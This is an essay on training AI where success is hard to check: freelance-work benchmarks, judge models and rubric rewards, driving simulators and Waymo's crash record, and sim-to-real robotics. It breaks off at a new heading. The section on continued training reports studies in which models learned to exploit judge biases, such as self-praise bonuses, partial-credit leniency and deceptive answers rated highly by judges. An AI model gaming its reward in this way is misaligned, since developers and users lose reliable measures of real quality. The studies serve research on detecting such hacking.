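Some of AI's most impressive results have come in proofs and algorithms, which computers can check. *New Frontier of AI*, a talk by Scale AI, which sells training data and environments, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where feedback on success is weak or comes late. Its evidence includes a finding that AI agents could automate only about 2.5% of real freelance work.

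That figure comes from the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers and commissioned a few more, for a total of 240. The projects included product designs, animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. Each came with the client's brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the brief and the files, and human judges compared its work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if most of the judges thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

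The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Part of the earlier rise came from a better test setup, in which the Center gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly at work whose success no program can check, such as making an animated advertisement that a client will like.

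It is weaker evidence against Wei's law, because people can check these projects quickly. A judge needed 11.4 minutes on average, about one-sixtieth of the time the median project took to produce. That speed suits testing better than training, since judging all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts would take about a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. The judges were fast partly because the early agents' work was so bad. More than a third of it was incomplete, and about a sixth included corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues expect checks to take longer as the work improves.

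The Center also found that models did no worse on the index's projects that had taken people longer. They finished some digital art and coding in minutes, but still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Music transcription should be easy to train under Wei's law, because a program can play a known score through artificial instruments and compare the model's transcription with the original. A good verifier is evidently not enough if the model processes audio poorly or if nobody has trained it on the task.

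Rodriguez (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, treats verifiability as one of several properties that a field needs. He takes up a suggestion from Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, that "grindability" matters just as much. The term presumably means the chance to practise a task repeatedly. Rodriguez thinks mathematics, code and board games have all of these properties, while computer use, robotics and open-ended office work each lack some.

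AI models don't consistently score higher on professional work that is easier to check, though the available tests use different tasks and standards, so they can't establish which fields AI is best at. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* report a top score of 75.5% on long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, though Mercor's business is supplying experts to AI developers. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that their research group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best two met 65% of the criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that the best model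 overall across 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, was bad at software engineering, the field with the most automatic tests, though this may only mean that its rivals are better at programming.

As with the proofs found by AI, outsiders can't tell from these results how the models acquired their abilities. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% may come partly from practice on checkable tasks, since agents often make interactive charts and 3D models by writing code, which is easy to test.

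The index also leaves out the work that would test Wei's claim most severely. Mazeika and colleagues accepted only projects that people could judge immediately. They excluded search engine optimisation, which aims to move a website up the search results, because its effects take time to appear. They also excluded tutoring, which depends on how a pupil responds, and jobs that require a team, such as project management.

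## Can a judge model stand in for a verifier?

When no program can check whether work is good, a developer can have a language model grade it. A judge model is fast enough to score every attempt in a training run, which no team of experts could do. But it also makes mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit. How much damage this does depends partly on the information the judge is given.

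### Comparing an answer with a reference

A judge's easiest job is to compare an answer with one that somebody has already written. Simple programs can do this for numbers, but they may reject "half" when the answer key says "0.5", and they can't assess a paragraph about contract law. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used a judge with 7 billion parameters instead. It receives the question *x*, the reference answer *y*\* and the model's answer *y*, and the reward is its confidence that the answer is correct:

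*r* = *P*(correct | *x*, *y*\*, *y*)

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model ten times its size, by 8.6%. The reference answers came from experts, web users and other models. The gains carried over to seven tests unlike the training data.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, do without the judge. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning *z*, and the reward is the probability that the model itself then gives to the reference answer:

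*r* = *P*(*y*\* | *x*, *z*)

Suppose the right answer is "12 days". If the model would write "12 days" 60% of the time after one piece of reasoning and 10% of the time after another, the first gets a reward of 0.6 and the second 0.1. A program that checked for an exact match would give the first a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average reward is the same, as long as only one wording is right. VeriFree, which uses this reward, matched or beat training with a judge on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, and it used less computing.

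VeriFree doesn't use a judge, so a model can't learn to exploit one, but it gives too little credit to right answers that are worded differently from the reference. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) see this as exchanging one error for another, since judges tend to accept wrong answers.

Long answers are also a problem because an answer's probability shrinks as it gets longer. If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, a six-token answer has a probability of 53% and a 100-token answer about 0.003%. *RLPR* (2025) describes VeriFree as limited to answers of fewer than seven tokens. ItCuses the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole answer, and that average would be 90% in both examples. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, this average ranked a right answer above a wrong one about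 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a judge model and 61% for a rule-based program.

### Scoring with a rubric

Many questions have good answers that share hardly any wording. A judge can rate such answers from 1 to 10, but the developer then has little control over what it looks for. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a strong model read a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria for that particular question. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion *j*, so that *c*ⱼ is 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

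*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the 780 from the patient's figures and recommends giving it all. Answer B recommends 150, explains why and warns of the danger, but shows no working.

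| Criterion | Label and weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential, 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential, 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important, 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the working, then notes the safer dose | Important, 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important, 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the acidity reading | Optional, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
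| Warns against correcting too fast | Pitfall, 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 5.3 in total | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

Training would favour the safer answer only if the judge grades carefully. The fourth criterion requires both the working and the safer dose. If a lenient judge credits Answer A for the working alone, Answer A's score rises to 0.45, almost level with Answer B's.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Having the judge score answers with a rubric instead of just rating them from 1 to 10 improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall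 rating, with no fixed weights for the criteria.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect its preferences. *Autorubric* (2026) gives a rough sense of how large this effect can be. Its training judge scored the model at 0.756 before training and 0.795 after. An independent judge, grading new answers, gave 0.772 and 0.795. That gain is about 40% smaller, though the different answers may explain some of the gap.

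### Learning from hints

Reference answers and rubrics both need somebody to know what a good answer contains. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to do without that knowledge. A proposer writes a request, such as a plan for changing careers, together with a short hint. A second model, the generator, answers the request without seeing the hint. The proposer's reward is based on how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator has the hint:

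*δ* = (1/*T*) Σ [log *P*(*a*ₜ | *q*, earlier tokens) − log *P*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *h*, earlier tokens)]

Here *q* is the request, *h* is the hint, and *a*ₜ is token *t* of the *T* tokens in the unaided answer. In the pairs used for training, *δ* averaged about 0.05, so the hint made each token roughly 5% less likely. The proposer is penalized for long hints and for requests that resemble one another. The generator then answers each request again, this time with the hint, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the unaided one.

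The experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters and averaged seven scores for chat, instruction following and mathematics. After two rounds, one model's average had risen from 33.95% to 35.43% and the other's from 42.77% to 43.90%, while R-Zero, which rewards agreement, made both models worse. On chat, the only open-ended test, the first model's score fell slightly, from 8.94% to 8.47%, and the second's rose from 24.12% to 27.86%.

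*δ* measures how much a hint changes an answer, so a misleading hint can also earn this reward. The mathematical guarantee in *G-Zero* assumes that the hinted answers are usually better, but the method cannot check this.

### A judge rewards only what it can recognise

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, ran G-Zero for longer and found that its performance peaked after two rounds. In their own system, a judge scores the answers and trains alongside the proposer and solver. When they froze the judge, the 4-billion-parameter solver improved for three rounds almost as fast as it did with a learning judge, then levelled off. Its score on open-ended tests rose from 9.58 before training to 16.37, compared with 20.81 when the judge kept learning. The solver probably levelled off because its answers had become too good for the frozen judge to tell the better ones from the worse ones.

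The judge can't learn from its own verdicts without reinforcing its own mistakes. Chu and colleagues therefore use pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. The solver trains to answer well and the proposer doesn't, so the solver's answer *y*⁺ should beat the proposer's answer *y*⁻. An answer that the models assemble from solutions to smaller subtasks should also beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt. Training reduces

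−log *σ*(*J*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *J*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *J* is the judge's score and *σ* turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

These assumptions were sometimes badly wrong. Chu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. It preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those pairs trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, so the solver-proposer pairs helped most while the assembled pairs were unreliable. The system improved for all ten rounds, but its judge began as a model that had already learned to predict preferences.

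### A critic that learned from mathematicians

DeepSeek had left proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training. Ten months later, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to assess proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker like Lean can't read. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs written by a model, giving 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The judge had to list a proof's problems and predict the score. If the experts gave *s* and the judge gave *s*′, its reward was

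*R*score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This left a loophole, because the judge could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reasons. The mathematicians graded the judge's criticisms as well, and the researchers used those grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's own scores for the quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

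The model that writes proofs also assesses its own work. Its reward is

*R* = 0.76*R*proof + 0.24*R*self

where *R*proof is the judge's score for the proof and *R*self is high when the model's assessment matches the judge's and gives sound reasons. A model that submits a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it correctly explains what is wrong, it earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

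As the proofs improved and their flaws became harder to find, Shao and colleagues had the judge examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier vote on every flaw the judge reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts. Mathematicians also assessed the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

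This is the best evidence that training against a judge can produce real improvement, because people checked the results. Proofs suit the method unusually well, though, because experts largely agree on what a valid proof is, and confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Any error in a proof is already on the page, so examining the proof 64 times may reveal it, but rereading legal advice that many times won't reveal how a court will rule.

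### What happens as training continues

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a judge's scores drift from better judgements during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models not used in training applied the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

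| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to earn undeserved credit. Its score from that judge kept rising, but its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. About a third of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, which is the mistake the lenient judge made with Answer A.

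The panel also consisted of models, although it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The experiment therefore shows only that a weak model judge's scores diverge from those of stronger model judges. Long training runs in which people regularly grade the answers would be better evidence, but they are expensive and rare.

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases a model will exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the judge a known bias. They added 0.5 to its score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and also recorded the score without the bonus. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps, so a short trial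 could miss a bias that shows up hundreds of steps later. The model learned to exploit a bonus sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Training with the unmodified judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Even high scores from a stronger judge can be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated one large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, models trained on their scores soon learned to exploit them, and the large model gave those models' answers lower scores. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high scores from the large model, but they did so by learning a kind of deceptive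 answer that both the smaller judges and the large model rated highly. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a well-known test judged by yet another model.

### What a rubric leaves out

Training with a judge can make answers worse even when the judge applies its rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

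This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. An answer that met all seven criteria in the bicarbonate example and then recommended a harmful second drug would still score 1.

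Gunjal and colleagues had already found signs of this problem. When they removed the criteria that describe pitfalls, their model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the models that write the rubrics are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. Developers often learn about such mistakes from users.

### Attempts to improve the judging

A stronger judge helps by making fewer errors of its own, but it doesn't correct errors in the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the strong judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide, because some judges that did well on fixed tests failed once a model was training against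 them.

Several judges may catch what one would miss. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges, and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed, beat every individual judge on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. The benefit of adding judges is limited because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones would.

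Tools can replace part of the judge's decision. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model translated its most common answer into Lean and tried to prove it. Training on the answers that passed worked almost as well as training on the true ones, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) avoids judging the hard problem. The model writes related programming problems that Python can check, practises on those and then attempts the original. This raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points on a set of difficult problems, but it didn't work where the model started with almost no chance of success. Neither method would help much with questions of taste, because Lean and Python can't check the answers.

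Developers can address omissions in a rubric by adding a penalty when a new fault appears. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) automates part of this. It keeps the judge fixed and revises the rubric's text to reduce false passes, which are attempts that the judge accepts but the environment's own result shows to have failed. This requires real results for at least some tasks. Rewriting instructions also doesn't always work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) revised a judge of code quality six times. Several changes to the rubric brought no improvement, but requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score did improve it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that people had labelled only 15 of the 54 examples in that test, and a model had labelled the rest.

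A small set of real results is most useful for deciding when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues could have kept the weak judge's full benefit by testing the model on HealthBench from time to time and ending the run at step 200. Correcting the training takes many more real results. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave a model a badly flawed verifier and replaced it with a perfect one on some of the steps. With the perfect verifier on every tenth step, training stalled temporarily instead of permanently, but preventing a complete collapse took the perfect verifier on every second step. Choosing which cases to check can reduce the number of real results needed. In another study, true answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

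### Where human judgement enters

All of these methods use human judgement, though at different points.

| Method | Main source of human judgement |
|---|---|
| Judge with a reference answer | Answers from experts and web users |
| VeriFree | The reference answers |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Reference answers, or criteria written by doctors |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Mathematicians' scores for proofs and for criticisms of proofs |
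| G-Zero | The text that trained the starting models |
| J-Zero | The same text, and the preferences that the starting judge had learned |

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to replacing human judgement, because its automatic labels eventually replaced the mathematicians' labels. The validity of a proof follows from logic, so more computing can substitute for more experts. Most of the other methods record human judgement so that a laboratory can reuse it. For example, a doctor who has seen what happens when a patient's blood chemistry changes too fast can turn that experience into a criterion. A model can then practise against it thousands of times without putting a patient at risk, but the criterion still depends on experience the doctor gained by treating patients.

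Deployment can also show a developer which judgements to store. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (AI Engineer, 2026), Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect describes developers using records of agents' failures to improve the scoring and create new tasks. They ask a human expert the most important questions, such as whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable. For the web shop, the result might be a rubric that requires support replies to warn of late deliveries before Christmas. If the warehouse later fixes the delays, the judge will keep rewarding the warning until somebody notices and changes the rubric.

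## How well does simulated training carry over to roads, robots, clinics and laboratories?

Developers who can't wait for results from real roads, patients or chemical reactions can simulate them. Simulations contain errors, as judge models do, and an agent that practises in one thousands of times will learn those errors too. Developers have tried this in driving, robotics, medicine and laboratory science, and each field now has real-world results to compare with the simulated ones.

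### Turning recorded drives into a simulator

A self-driving car records what its cameras, radar and laser scanners detect. Software uses these recordings to work out the layout of the road and the path of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian nearby. The simplest simulator replays those paths while a new version of the driving software controls the car. This works only while the new version drives much as the old one did. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier, a recorded van behind it keeps its original speed and passes through the car. Developers therefore train models on recorded traffic to control the other simulated road users, so that the van brakes too.

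How well a driving model appears to perform depends heavily on the type of test. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with the path a human driver took, one moment at a time. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, so its errors can accumulate. A model that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second looks nearly perfect in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test it moves a whole lane over in about 35 seconds.

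*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that adding more recorded driving did not improve closed-loop driving indefinitely. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had better results on a larger scale. Its *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance, including in closed-loop tests, improved as a power law in the computing used for training. As computing increased, the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. If computing is proportional to model size times data, then with a hundred times as much computing, the best model would be about 16 times as large but would need only about six times as much driving data.

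The kind of driving a model trains on also matters, since it learns little from another hour on an empty road. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites evidence that adding rare scenarios works better than adding scenarios at random.

A simulator can supply rare events on demand. Researchers at the University of Michigan trained simulated drivers to behave badly at critical moments, which cut the time and cost of testing about a thousandfold, according to Michigan Engineering (2023). The results then have to be corrected because these events are more common in the simulator than on the road. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles of real traffic but once in 100 simulated miles, each crash it causes in the simulator should count as a thousandth of a crash. Testers therefore need to know the real frequency. Mcity, the university's test site, bases its simulations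 on data from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit.

Practice in simulation can also improve a model trained on recorded driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained one model to imitate more than 100,000 miles of human driving, and another to imitate the same driving while also practising in a simulator through reinforcement learning. The two did about equally well in easy situations, but the second failed over 38% less often in the hardest ones.

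### Learning to drive without watching people

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) used no human driving in training. Its simulator, Gigaflow, filled roads with copies of the same driving program as it learned. Together they covered 1.6 billion kilometres, nearly four times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human. One machine with eight graphics processors produced 42 years of driving experience an hour. The trained program beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including tests based on recordings of human drivers in real traffic.

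Gigaflow leaves out much of what makes driving difficult. Its simulated drivers receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, with some random noise and some objects hidden, so they never have to recognise a cyclist in the rain. Success on these benchmarks is good evidence that a system can learn to plan its movements through self-play, but much weaker evidence that it could drive a car.

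Self-play can also produce driving that is effective but strange to people, as DORA's play was in Diplomacy. *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026) uses a similar remedy. The method rewards a simulated driver for reaching its goal safely and penalizes it for straying from human habits, which it learns from 30 minutes of recorded driving. Comparable methods use about 1,250 hours. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the trained drivers coordinated well with human drivers.

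The self-driving software company PlusAI (2026) trains simulated drivers through self-play and uses them to generate millions of difficult merges, cut-ins and near-misses for its SuperDrive system. The company describes its plans for the method but does not report how much safer the extra practice makes a vehicle.

### Waymo's record on real roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The improvement varied with the type of crash:

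| Type of crash with injuries | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. That may explain the last row, since even a careful driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

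The human rate is partly an estimate, because about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police and Waymo raises the police figures to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. For all crashes serious enough that a person would probably report them, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

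Even this record is too short to settle how the cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. American drivers have about one fatal crash for every 80 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than people. The fleet's software would also change over that distance. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology makes this point about Waymo's figures in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo's cars drive on roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and remote staff can help when a car gets stuck.

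The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had more trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a stretch of U.S. Route 101 closed for construction. In a separate incident, one tried to get around highway patrol cars slowing traffic. Six days later, California barred the company from driverless freeway operation and Waymo suspended it nationwide, though nobody had been hurt. Sataua reports that this was the second suspension of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had made corrections and gradually restored service from late July, but its cars kept entering closures.

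This failure is informative because Waymo knew about it. By 2021 the company had driven about 20 billion simulated miles, roughly a thousand for every mile on the road, and engineers can put cones and barriers in a simulator. Outsiders can't tell whether the simulated closures differed too much from real ones or whether the fault lay elsewhere, such as in the maps. Either way, Waymo didn't learn that its first correction had failed until its cars met more real closures.

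### Did driving take decades because practice was slow?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly. In Transformer's summary of the argument, driving followed a path of self-play much like AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that Waymo uses field trials to test every stage of development, whereas AlphaZero needed only games against itself. In slides for a talk, Narayanan says more generally that AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". Rare events, such as a box falling off a lorry ahead (Prospect's example), are a large part of the reason.

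The comparison is partly unfair because it counts every year of research on driving but only the final training run for chess. AlphaZero's nine hours of training followed more than six decades of work on computer chess, which began in about 1950. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so driving took less time than chess when measured the same way. Once the method exists, learning to drive in simulation can also be quick, as the 15-hour training run shows.

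The argument is much stronger for the work left once the cars could drive. AlphaZero adjusted its network about 700,000 times in nine hours, and every game ended with an exact result. Waymo's freeway service completed only one round of correction and release in the year after it opened to passengers in California, and the correction failed. More computing would not have made the construction season arrive sooner, and the company couldn't responsibly have sent a thousand cars into road closures to see what they did.

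Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that real-world testing limits the pace of progress, but the history of self-driving cars doesn't show that learning to drive must take decades. Much of the delay came from recognising objects, handling rare events and establishing that the cars were safe enough to release. A field where mistakes do little harm and a faulty product is easy to withdraw could move considerably faster.

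### Why robots drop things that they held in simulation

A robot's movements depend on quantities that nobody has measured precisely. A two-fingered gripper lifting a 500-gram box has to press with each finger by at least

*N* = *mg* / (2*μ*)

where *m* is the mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *μ* is the friction between finger and cardboard. If the simulator sets *μ* at 0.6, a force of 4.1 newtons is enough, and training might settle on 4.5. If the real figure is 0.45, the box needs 5.4 newtons and slips out. Researchers call such differences the sim-to-real gap. Cameras add to it when the real lighting or the position of the lens differs from the simulated one.

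One remedy is to vary whatever is uncertain, a method known as domain randomisation. In place of one simulator, the developer uses a whole family, with settings *ξ* for friction, weight, lighting and so on, and trains the robot's controller *π* to maximise its average reward across them:

E[*R*(*π*, *ξ*)]

If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.9 during training, the controller learns to press with about 8.2 newtons, which holds the real box safely but may crush a box of eggs. A wide range therefore tends to produce cautious behaviour, unless the controller can tell from the first touch how slippery the object is.

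OpenAI used this method at large scale in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). A simulated hand practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years while a program kept widening the range of sizes, weights and friction. The real hand then solved the cube 60% of the time for moderate scrambles and 20% for the hardest. This showed that a controller trained in simulation could do delicate work in the real world, but that even this much practice did not make it reliable.

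### The case for rebuilding real scenes

A simulator can be closer to reality when it is built from a particular real scene. World Labs, a company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, describes such a system in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). Engineers record a robot, its sensors, the objects around it and demonstrations of a task, such as packing a box with two arms. Software reconstructs the scene, and the engineers check whether the same sequence of commands moves the objects the same way in the simulation as in reality. They then vary the lighting, clutter, physics and camera position to turn one task into thousands of versions.

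World Labs reports that controllers trained entirely in these simulations worked on several kinds of robot and ran for hours. It also reports that tests in simulation predicted which controllers would do better on real hardware. This could prove as useful as the first result, because a team could discard bad controllers without wearing out a robot. The company says the training used "zero real-world training data". That is true of the controllers' practice, but building each scene requires real recordings and demonstrations. Objects such as cables and packaging also bend in ways that simple models can't capture.

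Kyle Vedder makes a broader case for simulation in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He expects robotics to follow language models, which first learned by imitation and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. A robot trained only by imitation can't reliably tell what causes what, because it only observes. Developers currently fix its mistakes by adding human corrections to the training data. Vedder thinks people can't keep doing this for every new task, so he has "a high degree of confidence" that reinforcement learning in simulators rebuilt from real scenes will win.

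His proposal still begins with real recordings. He writes that GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to train on both first-person video of people and recordings of human-controlled robots, and that it could control robots on basic tasks without task-specific training. Simulation would then refine the abilities learned from real data, much as training on checkable tasks refines a language model.

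### The case for real robots

Real data are expensive because robotics has no equivalent of the internet. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens of text that already existed. But to record a robot folding a shirt, a company needs a robot and a person to control it. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

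Companies have nonetheless collected large real-world datasets. In November 2025, Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a robot model trained on more than 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Its performance improved predictably with more data, as language models' performance does.

Robots can also learn on the job. The same month, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described its approach in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience*. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions into movements. The robot first learns from demonstrations. It then attempts the task while a person steps in to correct serious mistakes, and a second network learns to estimate how close each moment is to success. Training favours the actions that improved this estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding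 varied laundry, this method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Practice on real robots is slow but can be feasible. If each attempt takes two minutes and resetting the task takes one, a single robot would need about 30 years of non-stop work to make as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training, while a thousand robots would need 11 days. The total, about 265,000 robot-hours, is close to the size of Generalist AI's collection. A developer with enough money can therefore get a lot of real practice on short tasks, as long as a person or a program can reset them and recognise success.

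Nobody has yet compared simulated and real-world training on the same robot, tasks and budget. Simulation has the stronger record where the physics is well understood, as in flying a drone or walking on four legs. For cloth, liquids and cables, the best evidence so far comes from training on real objects. The two approaches also combine well, because recordings from working robots can be used to rebuild a simulator.

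### Simulated patients and real ones

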